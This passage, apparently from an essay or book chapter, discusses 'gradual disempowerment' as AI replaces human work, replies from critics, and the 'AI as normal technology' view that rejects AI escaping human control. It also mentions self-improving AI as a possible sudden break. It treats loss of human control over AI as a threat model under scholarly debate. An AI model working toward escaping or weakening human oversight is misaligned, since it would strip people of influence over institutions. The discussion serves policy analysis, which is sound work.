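Dependence on AI could also grow until people had little influence left, without anyone choosing this. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this *gradual disempowerment*. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces human work and thought, that need shrinks. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Each step might be sensible by itself, and a legislature could still have legal power over AI after the people it represents had lost their influence on what it does.

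Some AI safety researchers object that powerful people rarely give power away. If AI systems do what their owners want, a minister or a shareholder can ask where a change is leading and refuse it. Power might then end up with a few people, which would be bad but is a different problem.

Defenders of the argument reply that such caution would be a competitive disadvantage, because a company whose managers take a week to decide would lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds. The critics doubt that only the fastest company would survive, and they expect its owners to keep control of the profits. Much therefore depends on how fierce the competition is. It could be very fierce between armies or trading firms, but no rival will put a benefits agency out of business for keeping its officers.

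*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out opposition and conflict. The votes against data centres are a good example of such opposition. But people organised against buildings they could see. They may be much slower to resist a dependency that builds up inside offices, as claimants were with fraud scores.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent actors. They reject the idea of AI as something that escapes human control. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives organisations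 and governments many opportunities to shape the result. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society.

This fits a fraud score well, since the score has no effect until an agency acts on it. It fits a dangerous published model less well, because someone can misuse one without any institution's cooperation. Slowness gives an agency time to test a new system, but it can also keep a bad one in place for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

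Their view also depends on how AI progresses. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near AI that could repeatedly improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says people should take the possibility of such AI seriously, and that his framework holds unless self-improving AI or something similar causes a sudden break. Even without such a break, faster progress would make some precautions less useful. If an agency changed its model every few months, a five-year holdout would mostly describe models it no longer used.
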